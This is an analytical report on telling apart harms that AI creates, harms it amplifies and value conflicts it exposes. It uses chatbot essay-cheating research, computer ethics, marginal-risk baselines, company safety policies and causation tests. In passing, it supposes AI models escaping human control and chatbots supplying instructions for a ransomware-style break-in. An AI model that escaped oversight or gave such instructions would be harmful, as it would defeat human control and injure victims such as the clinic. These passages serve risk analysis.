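# Telling harms AI creates apart from conflicts it exposes

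## The question and where it comes from

Critics blame artificial intelligence (AI) for many kinds of harm, from biased lending decisions to lost jobs and cheating at school. These complaints cover different situations. An AI system may cause a harm that would not have happened without it. It may make an old harm easier to inflict or more common. Or it may make people notice a disagreement they already had, such as over what counts as a fair decision or what schooling is for. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s over the related question of whether computers raise new moral problems or only old ones in a new form.

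### Essays written by chatbots

A student asks a chatbot for an essay on the causes of the First World War, changes a few phrases and hands it in. Anyone with an internet connection has been able to do this since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people object to it for different reasons. Some object that the student gets credit for work they did not do, which is unfair to honest classmates and misleads employers who read the transcript. Others object that a student who skips the writing also skips the learning. Some objections depend on the purpose of the assignment. If the essay is meant to produce a competent text, a chatbot is a tool like a spelling checker, but if it is meant to make the student struggle with an argument, the chatbot lets the student avoid that struggle.

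Chirikov (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, provides decent evidence on grades, using more than 500,000 of them from 319 courses at a large Texas university from 2018 to 2025. Syllabuses published just before ChatGPT's release showed how much writing and coding each course required, the tasks chatbots do best. In courses heavy in such work, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points after the release, an increase of about 30% from the 2022 level. The rise was larger where homework counted for more of the grade, which should not have happened if the cause were better learning or stronger students. Chirikov could not see which students used AI, so the case that AI raised grades depends on that pattern. Grades were also climbing long before chatbots. At Harvard, A's went from 24% of all grades in 2005 to 60.2% in 2025, and ChatGPT was available for only the last three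 of those years.

Findings on lost practice are mixed. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar topic and write a short essay about it, and randomly assigned which students could use AI. A week later everyone took a test and wrote another essay without help. On average, the students with AI access learned more, scoring 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test and 5.1 points higher on the later one. The essay example concerns the students who had the chatbot do their writing. Their first essays were much better than the control group's (by 0.54 standard deviations). A week later that advantage was gone, but they did about as well as students who had written their own essays. Because students chose how to use the chatbot, those who had it write for them may have differed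 from the others to begin with.

A single short laboratory session may also miss the main danger, which is that students use chatbots to save time. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for this in ten years of logs from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which the student has to manipulate on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. On supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% by the same comparison, although the confidence interval runs from 2% to 44%. They also cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 students, in which unrestricted use of GPT-4 raised scores during mathematics practice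 by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without it by 17%. Both studies concern mathematics, but writing teachers worry about the same mechanism in essay writing.

No experiment can settle what essays are for. Denise Pope, who studies cheating in American high schools, told the Stanford Graduate School of Education that before ChatGPT, help from a parent or tutor did not count as cheating, and that students in focus groups wonder why they can't get the same kind of help from a chatbot. Contractor and Reyes make the related point that students who see college mainly as a way to signal their ability to employers have less reason to use AI for learning than those who came to build skills.

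Surveys give little support to another common assumption, that chatbots have made cheating far more common. Kappan, a magazine for educators, cites research from 2009 to 2012 in which more than 80% of high school students cheated in some way. *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024), from the student wellbeing nonprofit Challenge Success, compared anonymous answers at three high schools before and after ChatGPT's release and found that cheating had stayed about level. Its follow-up, *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026), covered 4,354 students at six schools a year and a half after the release and again found no change in the pattern. Teenagers have a different impression of their classmates. In a Pew survey reported in *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'* (Small, 2026), nearly 60% said that students at their school use chatbots to cheat "very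 often" or "somewhat often".

Both findings can be true. The before-and-after surveys count students who admit to cheating, so the count doesn't change when a student who used to copy from a friend copies from a chatbot instead. It also leaves out students who don't think of chatbot help as cheating. The surveys cover only a few schools, and the answers date from no later than 2024. According to Small, teenagers' use of chatbots for homework has since doubled in a single year.

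The largest university survey measured cheating with AI, so it has no rate from before AI for comparison. More than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities answered it in the spring of 2024, and at least 9% of those who used generative AI had cheated with it. The figure was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. The survey doesn't show how many of these students would have cheated some other way without AI. Igor Chirikov, who led it, told Kapoor in an interview for UC Berkeley that nobody yet knows whether frequent use leads students to cheat or whether students inclined to cheat use the tools more.

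### Harm claims and three verdicts

These findings do not add up to one answer about AI and cheating, because they address different questions. It helps to break the topic into *harm claims*, each a specific statement that AI makes someone worse off in a named way. An example is "Chatbots let students earn grades for work they did not do, at the expense of classmates who did theirs." "AI is ruining education" does not qualify, because it does not specify who is harmed or how.

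This report sorts claims about AI harm into three categories. A *created harm* would not happen without the AI system. An *amplified harm* existed before, but AI makes it more frequent, more severe or easier to inflict, or lets more people inflict it. An *exposed conflict* is a pre-existing disagreement about values that the AI system makes visible or urgent. These labels are not standard, but the ideas behind them have a long history in computer ethics.

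Unearned grades look at first like an amplified harm, since students could always copy from each other or pay a ghostwriter. The quarrel over what essays are for looks like an exposed conflict. Lost practice is harder to place because a student who copied from a friend lost the practice too, but the fall in study time on ALEKS began only after ChatGPT's release. A possible created harm is that teachers wrongly suspect honest students of using a chatbot, a suspicion nobody could have faced in 2015. But if the claim is worded more broadly, as "students face false accusations of cheating", the harm existed long before chatbots. The wording can decide the verdict, which is a reason to fix it before arguing about the cause.

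People who classify whole domains soon make mistakes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the university survey, OECD's *Widespread AI-Assisted Cheating Among University Students in the US* (2026), counts the results as a harm from the misuse of AI because cheating breaks the rules of academic honesty and may infringe someone's intellectual property. That label groups students who would have cheated anyway with students who cheated because chatbots made it tempting, and it is only clear if everyone agrees on where help ends and cheating begins. Someone looking at the high school surveys could make the opposite mistake and conclude from flat cheating rates that chatbots have done schools no harm, even though students could be learning less while cheating at the same rate.

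### Does a new machine make a new moral problem?

Walter Maner encountered an early version of the problem in 1976 while teaching a medical ethics course. He noticed that cases involving computers often raised considerations that other cases did not, and proposed a separate field for them. *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics* (Bynum, 2000) recounts that Maner defined this field as the study of ethical problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology". "Aggravated" and "created" correspond closely to amplified and created harms.

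The philosopher James Moor gave the best-known account of why computers cause moral trouble in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985). He argued that computers give people new capabilities and therefore new choices, and that often no rules exist for those choices, or the existing rules seem inadequate. Moor called this a policy vacuum. Writing a rule is rarely enough to fill the vacuum, because people may not agree on what kind of thing they are regulating. A legislator who wants to protect computer programs has to decide whether a program is the expression of an idea, which copyright covers, a process, which patents cover, or just an idea that nobody can own. Debating the options also makes people spell out what they value, sometimes for the first time.

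Moor excluded some wrongs involving computers from computer ethics. When a burglar steals office equipment that includes computers, the ordinary law and ethics of theft cover the case completely. Moor thought computers were distinctive because people can shape them to do any activity with inputs, outputs and logical steps connecting them, so they spread into nearly every institution. Moor expected people's questions to change as computers spread. At first, people ask how well a computer does a job. Once it has become part of the activity, they ask what the activity is for. Moor's example was vote counting. In the 1984 US presidential election, television networks used computers to project the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting, and the issue became what a fair election is. Moor predicted that in schools the question would move from "How well do computers educate?"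 to "What is education?", as it has in the argument over chatbot essays.

In *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, a revised version of a 1996 paper, Maner (1999) defended the stronger view that computers create moral issues that come up nowhere else. On what Maner called the weaker view, computers transform some moral issues so thoroughly that the issues deserve study in their altered form. Maner no longer thought that problems that computers merely aggravated deserved special status. To count as unique, an issue had to involve computers essentially, exploit some property that only computers have, and be one that would not have arisen without them. Maner also allowed a milder version of the last condition, that the issue would not have arisen in its present, highly altered form.

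The test was to search for analogies. A computer case was new if people could find no similar case, involving some other machine, from which they could carry over their moral intuitions. On 19 September 1989 the computer system of a hospital in Washington, D.C. broke down because its calendar had counted 32,768 days since the start of 1900, one more than its memory format could hold. A car's odometer also rolls over at its limit, but the engine and brakes keep working, so the comparison misses what made the hospital's failure serious. In another example, a programmer takes half a cent a month from each of 100,000 bank accounts and makes $6,000 a year, while no victim loses anything they would care about.

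Some of Maner's eight examples are weaker. One is a fall in share prices in September 1986, which is an amplified harm because many analysts thought computerised trading had accelerated it but not started it. Another is the loss of records stored in obsolete file formats, where Maner grants that the underlying moral issue is as old as civilisation. Floridi and Sanders (2002) reviewed the list in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics* and judged that none of the cases was uncontroversially unique.

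Deborah Johnson, who wrote the field's first major textbook, took the more conservative side. *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues* (Johnson, 2001) described the problems as new species of traditional moral issues about privacy, property, harm and responsibility. Johnson argued that people could not recognise a problem as a moral one unless it connected to moral ideas they already had. But Johnson did not conclude that old rules apply automatically, because someone first has to decide which familiar thing the new thing resembles. For example, there is no established answer to whether an email is like a postcard, a letter or a phone call, yet the answer affects how much privacy its sender should expect.

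Johnson also separated possibilities that computers create from possibilities they only make easier. Nobody could launch a computer virus before there were computers. A shop could always have kept a record of every sale, but this took great trouble and expense until computers made it effortless. Floridi and Sanders objected that talk of "new species" hides the disagreement without resolving it, since a new species can be very close to its ancestors or very far from them. They took a middle position, that the problems are not clearly unique but are new enough that the standard ethical theories cannot handle them unaided. Their objection to Johnson is fair if the aim is to find a foundation for a whole academic field. It matters less to someone sorting individual claims, who can ask how far each one departs from its ancestor.

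Chatbot essays also reveal a gap in Maner's test. Maner allowed only analogies with other machines, but the obvious analogies for a chatbot are people. Intuitions carry over easily from both ghostwriters and tutors, but they lead to opposite conclusions. A student who used a ghostwriter didn't earn the grade, for a reason teachers have always understood, while a student who used a tutor did. Which comparison fits depends on how much the student asked the chatbot to do and what the teacher wanted from the essay, so this is Johnson's email problem again. Maner was still right to ask whether a problem would have arisen without the technology, and right that a large enough fall in cost can change what a wrong looks like. Johnson's distinction between creating and facilitating is the most useful for sorting harms. Moor saw that some of the loudest arguments about a machine would be about the purpose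 of the institution using it. All three were arguing over whether computer ethics deserved to be its own field, which pushed them towards a single answer for computing as a whole, but a person deciding what to do about essays doesn't need one.

### Who should act

Whether an AI system created a harm, amplified one, or exposed a conflict affects who should act and how. When the system created the harm, the company that built it or the organisation using it can often end the harm by changing or withdrawing the system. When the system amplified a harm, it is also possible to address the older weakness that the system exploits. An exposed conflict has no technical remedy, because the people who disagree still have to reach a decision or find a way to live without one.

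The older weakness behind unearned grades is that universities award marks for work nobody watched a student do. They could shift weight from homework to supervised exams, and Chirikov's results suggest that this would help. But Chirikov told Kapoor that timed exams test only a narrow group of skills, and that reworking a piece of writing is part of how people learn. So a university could protect its grades in a way that gives students less practice. Software that detects AI text looks less promising, because other software already exists to disguise such text. Chirikov advised departments to set their own policies, since responsible use of AI means different things in different subjects. That is sensible for the dispute over purpose, which no chatbot company has the standing to settle for a school.

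People can mistake a conflict of values for a product defect, which leaves engineers to decide what essays are for. They can also dismiss a real harm as another culture war, and then students keep losing skills while adults argue about principles.

There is no standard published procedure for sorting harm claims. The one used in what follows takes its parts from research on risk, causation and computer ethics, and only the combination is new. It has four steps:

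1. State the harm: who is worse off, and in what way.
2. Choose a baseline, meaning the situation to compare with the world that contains the AI system. The difference between the two is the marginal risk.
3. Test for causation, by asking whether the harm would have happened anyway.
4. Test for a conflict of values, by asking whether people would still object if the system worked perfectly, and whether they would still disagree if they agreed on all the facts.

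## Stating the harm and choosing a baseline

A harm claim has to name a victim, an actor, a pathway from the AI system to the harm, a scale and a period. Nobody can test the common worry that "AI will make fraud worse", because it leaves out who loses money, who takes it and what AI contributes. That worry covers many specific claims, such as "Over the next twelve months, criminals with no technical training will use voice-cloning software to phone people over 70 in Britain, pose as a grandchild in trouble, and take at least £1 million more from them than they would have taken without it." An investigator could start testing this claim now, using police records of the same trick from before the software existed.

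No published template has exactly these five parts. The actor and the pathway come from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which asks analysts to name a misuse, describe how someone would carry it out, and specify who that person is and what resources they have. The scale and the period come from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which discusses how to limit the risk that companies and regulators will accept. Such a limit might be that the chance of criminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. The victim is added here because one event can harm people in different ways. In a voice-cloning scam, the grandparent loses money and the grandchild loses control over their own voice, and those two claims may get different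 verdicts.

The choice of period can change the answer. Aviation regulators count risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues think twelve months might suit AI companies, which plan by the year, but a one-year claim could miss a biological weapon, which may take a group several years to build. The choice of place matters too, because a claim about Britain suits a British police force but is too narrow for a software company that sells worldwide.

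Narrow claims are easier to test, but they make each harm look small. American regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, each at 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same total. Someone who splits AI fraud into thirty claims can truthfully report that each harm is minor, so the harms need to be added up before anyone decides whether the total is tolerable.

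### Marginal risk

Koessler and colleagues define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. For a harm that happens often, that comes to an expected loss over the period. Marginal risk is then a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the AI system − risk in the baseline

Suppose 2,000 people a year would fall for the grandchild trick without voice cloning and lose £5,000 each, or £10 million. With voice cloning, 2,600 people would lose the same amount each, or £13 million. The marginal risk is the difference, £3 million a year. It is negative if the AI system makes people safer.

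*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out this calculation for harms that have occurred before. The researchers first estimate the risk without language models, using past frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimate how much the models add. They note that the method works differently for scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, because those have no baseline. When the baseline risk is zero, AI adds all of the risk, so the harm is one that AI creates.

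The increase should be stated in absolute terms. Koessler and colleagues point out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill so many more people. A percentage can also make a rare harm look alarming. For example, a rise from one case to three is an increase of 200%. A created harm starts from zero, so its percentage increase is undefined.

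### The six-part framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed their framework for open foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. The developer of such a model cannot take it back or watch how people use it. The framework adapts threat modelling, a method from computer security, and has six steps. The researchers worked through it for fake sexual images of real people, made without their consent:

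1. Identify the threat. Individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, make images of people they know and of public figures.
2. Describe the existing risk. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a Telegram bot running on older software had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit, Stop NCII, coordinates removal across platforms.
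4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users can adapt an open model to depict one particular person, and once somebody shares the adapted model, people with no special skill can use it. The researchers found several real incidents.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible. Cracking down on models built for this purpose, and on the images themselves, is.
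6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released.

The same steps led to a different answer for software that automatically searches for security holes. The researchers judged the marginal risk to be low because hackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use the new models too, and they knew of no case in which an attacker had succeeded with an open model. They reached this conclusion in March 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. They stated these assumptions, so a reader in late 2026 can see what to recheck before relying on the conclusion.

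Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to disinformation, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong, but such a study does not by itself show that open models made society less safe.

The framework covers deliberate misuse, so some steps need adapting for other harms. A biased lending model has no attacker, so the actor is the bank that uses it, and the existing defences are measures such as appeals and audits. People are most likely to skip step five. A harm can look large when a model comes out and shrink once banks, platforms or schools adjust, and an estimate that leaves out these adjustments will be too high.

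### Five possible baselines

The subtraction means little until someone chooses the baseline to subtract. Koessler and colleagues observe that, for many AI risks, it is unclear whether the baseline should include existing AI systems and, if so, whose.

A world without AI is the natural baseline for asking whether AI created or amplified a harm, because comparing against it captures everything AI has contributed. Experimenters usually approximate it by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only internet search. The difference in how well the two groups do is called uplift. This comparison gets harder to arrange each year as AI spreads into the ordinary tools that the second group would use.

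Fixing a past year avoids that difficulty. The AI company Anthropic does this for one danger in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. It asks whether a model could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, compared with a world that has only "the best AI models as of 2023". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, says fixed baselines are consistent and clear, but warns that they could hold back a developer whose rivals take fewer precautions. The choice of year also needs care, because any harm AI was already doing by then counts as normal.

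When an AI system takes over a job from people, the obvious comparison is with how well the people did it. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose a method for cases where nobody can check the right answer, perhaps because the outcome comes years later or checking costs too much. The assessor compares the new process with the old one on measurable properties, such as consistency. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reports a trial of this approach on the evaluation of tenders, the bids that companies submit for contracts. Across 200 invented cases, a human working with AI was inconsistent slightly less often than two humans working together, by 0.2%. That gap is too small to count as an improvement, but it suggests that the new process is no less consistent. Consistency also doesn't establish accuracy, since two evaluators can agree on the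 wrong bid every time. Even with the same error rate as a person, an AI system will do more damage if an organisation uses it for ten times as many decisions.

A company can also compare a new model with its own previous one. This comparison is convenient because the company has full access to both models, and it isolates what the new release changes. Or the company can compare the model with what competitors already offer, which bears on the narrower question of whether releasing it would add any danger to a world that already contains the others. Both baselines change as companies release new models.

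### How a moving baseline drifts

Suppose a company will release any model that adds no more than 5% to the risk of the one before. After ten releases at that limit, the risk has risen by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), even though every release passed the test. After fifteen, it has more than doubled. Each release also adds more risk than the last. If the original level meant 1,000 victims a year, the first release adds 50 and the tenth adds 78.

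If the baseline had stayed fixed at the original level, the same 5% limit would have blocked the second release, which is 10.25% above that level. A moving baseline is also easy to game. A model that adds 10% in one release fails the test, but the company can reach the same point with two releases that add 4.9% each.

The 5% figure is invented, and real risk need not climb so steadily, because defences improve too. But people who study these policies worry about the shape of the curve. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, and calls it "a slippery slope" for a developer to justify each open release by comparison with its last one.

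Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, sort baselines into two groups. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that the policies didn't consistently specify which baseline they used, so two companies could both report a small marginal risk and mean different things. They argue that under post-AI baselines, each new model can seem to add little risk while the total risk becomes unacceptable. They want developers to state their baseline, be more open about the factors behind a risk, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it gets too high.

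The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges the danger, which it calls "risk creep", and describes the choice of baseline as an open question. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still lists this choice among the field's unsolved problems. For sorting harm claims, though, the choice is fairly easy. Anyone who wants to know whether AI created or amplified a harm needs a pre-AI baseline, because a post-AI baseline subtracts part of the effect they are trying to measure.

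### Comparing with competitors

Companies deciding whether to release a model have often considered their rivals' models. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, reviewed this practice in October 2025. By then, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and how they will respond. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of these frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models.

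| Company | Position in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures |
| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Could adjust security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
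| Meta | Counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Measured what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Measured what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave detailed reasons. Anthropic argued that if a rival had already released a dangerous model without protection, relaxing its own safeguards would add only a small amount of risk. OpenAI argued that such a release would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. Under conditions it set for itself, OpenAI would have to confirm the rival's release rigorously, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues suspect that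 the time and money safeguards require also matter, though no framework gives this as a reason.

The argument depends on facts that a company can rarely establish. The company has to know that the rival's model is as dangerous as it seems, and companies struggle to determine this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections without being sure that the model needed them. A company also has to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker, but rivals keep some safeguards secret and nobody can reliably measure how well they work.

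Even with perfect information, the total risk stays level only under certain conditions. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon may already be able to get it from an unprotected model. A second unprotected model then adds no risk if the terrorist knows about the first, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold. A terrorist may know only the more famous model, or may find an open model too difficult to run. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either alone.

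For accidents the argument is weaker still. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the number of people it hurts depends on how many people use it, so a second careless company means more victims. The same goes for loss of control. If one model carries a 1% chance of escaping human control, two such models whose failures are independent carry a chance of 1.99%, almost double. (When either of two models would have been enough to cause a harm, there is a further difficulty about which of them caused it, which belongs to the test for causation.)

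Competitor baselines can also let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone, because each company that relaxes its safeguards gives the next one a reason to do so. This can happen suddenly, after one company defects, or slowly, through small changes that nobody adds up.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, no longer contains the clause about lowering safeguards, but comparison with competitors now has a larger role. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow those industry recommendations unilaterally. Its reason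 is that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

The new policy also adds checks for cases where Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small. Anthropic must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to press for regulation. If the argument about its small share plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. The policy also commits Anthropic, if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, to delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, and delay until it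 can.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summed up the change as the end of Anthropic's commitment not to release potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". That is broadly right, but the earlier promise was already conditional. Anthropic had allowed itself to lower safeguards in an extreme emergency since 2023 and in response to a competitor since October 2024, and in 2026 the exception became part of the policy's basic design.

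### Does marginal risk excuse recklessness?

Mowshowitz's complaint is one version of a wider objection, that marginal risk lets every company defend itself by saying someone else is worse. Koessler and colleagues describe how this could become self-reinforcing. If each company includes the risk it expects from competitors in its baseline, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to, even if none of them lies or miscalculates.

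Other industries rarely accept the excuse. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator that it may cut back on safety because a competitor has killed more passengers. European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Under a competitor clause, by contrast, the worst model on the market can lower the standard. The nearest parallel is in biosecurity. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, but those laboratories work under strict government oversight.

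The main reply is that a decision should depend on the difference it makes. If a company withholds a model and the same danger arises from another source, people lose the model's benefits without becoming any safer. Ignoring the baseline also leads people to blame AI for things that would have happened without it, such as by counting a chatbot's answer as a new danger when the same facts are on Wikipedia.

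This reply defends subtraction better than it defends competitor baselines. If the baseline is a world without AI, a company's model keeps its full share of the risk however badly its rivals behave. The company has an excuse only if the baseline includes its rivals' models, which assumes that nothing can be done about them. Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Critics dispute that those risks are unavoidable, since regulation or an agreement between companies could reduce them. Anthropic partly addresses this objection by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. Publishing both the absolute and the marginal risk is a sensible minimum for any company that relies on the comparison.

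### A baseline for essays

The complaint about unearned grades could become this harm claim: "Between 2023 and 2025, students at American public universities who had chatbots write their homework received more A grades than they would otherwise have earned, which made the A's of honest classmates worth less to employers." The baseline is the same universities without chatbots, and 2022 is a reasonable stand-in because almost all of it came before ChatGPT. A 2023 baseline would hide the first effects, and comparing this year's chatbot with last year's would hide nearly all of them, since last year's could already write a passable essay. Grades were already rising before chatbots, so the 2022 baseline needs to be adjusted to where grades would have been by 2025 if that rise had continued. Of Chirikov's two figures for the increase in A's, 13 percentage points is the one to use, rather than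 30%. For the claim about lost practice, the baseline depends on what each student would have done without a chatbot, since those who would have copied from a friend had little practice to lose.

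## Testing whether AI caused the harm

The obvious test for causation is whether the harm would also have happened in the baseline. Lawyers call this the but-for test because it asks whether the victim would have suffered the harm but for the defendant's act. If the harm would have happened anyway, the act probably didn't cause it. The test is quick and usually reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, it is by far the dominant official test of factual cause in the criminal and injury law of English-speaking countries, although courts often modify or abandon it in practice.

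### Where the but-for test breaks

The test depends on what would have happened without the act, which is hard to prove. Suppose someone destroys a life preserver on a tug, and a crewman later falls overboard and drowns. Nobody can know whether a shipmate would have thrown it in time, or far enough. The test is also vague until someone specifies what would have replaced the act. For a student, "without the chatbot" could mean with a search engine, with a rival chatbot or with no help, so the choice of baseline has to come first.

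Applied literally, the test also counts too many things as causes. Suppose a railway company wrongly delays a train, and much later a flood hits the train further down the line. Without the delay the train would have escaped the flood, but few people would say the delay caused the damage. The test would likewise count the factory that made a chatbot's chips as a cause of every piece of bad advice the chatbot gave.

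The but-for test also has the opposite fault, which matters more for AI. When two things are each enough to cause a harm, neither counts as a cause under the test.

### Two chatbots and a break-in

A man wants to lock a dental clinic's patient records and demand money to unlock them. He doesn't know how to get into the clinic's computers, so he asks chatbot A and chatbot B at the same time. Both give him the same working instructions. He follows them, and the clinic pays him £20,000.

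If either chatbot had not answered, the man would still have had the other's instructions. By the but-for test, then, neither answer caused the clinic's loss. That result is absurd, because he could not have caused the loss without instructions.

Courts faced this problem long before computers. When two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, each is liable, even if either fire alone would have destroyed it. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of US law, adopted the same rule. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022) quotes the Institute's text, which says that if several acts would each have caused a physical harm on their own, each counts as a factual cause of it.

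This difficulty disappears if the question is about AI as a whole. Without either chatbot, the man would have had no instructions, so the but-for test gives the right answer. Anyone who sorts harm claims by comparison with a world without AI can keep using it. A court or regulator that wants to know what chatbot A's maker did needs a more precise test.

### A necessary element of a sufficient set

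The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the best-known repair, the NESS test, from earlier work by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. The name stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under the test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were all present and together enough to produce the harm, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it.

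For the clinic, one such list is chatbot A's instructions, the man's intention and the clinic's weak security. Together, these three were enough to cause the harm, but the other two would not have been enough without the instructions, so chatbot A's answer was a cause. A second list, with chatbot B's instructions in place of A's, shows that B's answer was also a cause. The test works because the list for one chatbot may leave out the other's answer, even though the man had both on his screen.

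*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) states the test more formally. An event A₁ is a cause of an outcome E if there is a set S = {A₁, …, Aₖ} of events such that:

- every event in S actually occurred;
- S is sufficient for E;
- S without A₁ is not sufficient for E.

The same work notes that this leaves "sufficient" undefined. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, defines it using equations that describe how each event depends on others. Let A = 1 if chatbot A gives the instructions, B = 1 if chatbot B does, and H = 1 if the clinic loses its money. If the man's intention and the weak security are held fixed, the equation is H = A ∨ B, where ∨ means "or". A = 1 is sufficient for H = 1 because it makes H = 1 whatever the value of B. If neither A nor B is specified, H could be 0, so A = 1 is a necessary element of a sufficient set. The same is true of B =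 1.

Critics object that the test depends on reliable general laws, which exist for fires but hardly for human decisions. This limits the test in cases of AI misuse, where the harm usually depends on somebody's decision. The clinic example avoids the problem only by assuming that the man would act on any instructions he got.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

In another version of the story, the man asks only chatbot A, which gives him the instructions. If it had refused, he would have gotten them from chatbot B. Under the but-for test, chatbot A's answer is again not a cause, but this time chatbot B did nothing.

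The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl designed their definition of actual causation partly for such cases. It keeps the but-for question and lets the analyst hold some facts fixed as they really were. Here, the man never used chatbot B. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes chatbot A's answer, the clinic keeps its money, so chatbot A's answer was a cause of the loss.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the simplest of the three versions. An event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if:

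- **AC1:** X = x and φ both happened.
- **AC2:** for some set W of other variables, freezing W at its actual values and changing X to another value x′ would have prevented φ.
- **AC3:** no smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, AC2 is just the but-for test. Halpern's own illustration has two children, Suzy and Billy, throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. The chatbots have the same structure. Let A and B now mean that each chatbot is willing to help, and let F_A and F_B mean that the man follows its instructions:

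F_A = A

F_B = B and not F_A

H = F_A ∨ F_B

The actual values are A = 1, B = 1, F_A = 1, F_B = 0 and H = 1. Setting A to 0 changes F_B to 1, so H stays at 1 and the but-for test fails. If we hold F_B at its actual value of 0, setting A to 0 changes H to 0, so chatbot A's help meets AC2. Chatbot B's willingness does not, because the man followed chatbot A's instructions and no change to B could have changed the result.

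In the original story, with both answers on the screen, Halpern's version identifies the pair of answers as the cause and each answer as "part of a cause". Changing A alone leaves H = 1, whether or not B is frozen, and only changing both prevents the loss. The 2001 and 2005 versions instead count each answer as a cause in its own right, because they allow the analyst to imagine that chatbot B had refused, even though it did not.

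| Test | The man uses both answers | He uses A's answer, with B as a backup |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither is a cause | Neither is a cause |
| NESS | Each is a cause | Only A is a cause |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Each is a cause | Only A is a cause |
| Halpern's 2015 version | Each is part of a cause | Only A is a cause |

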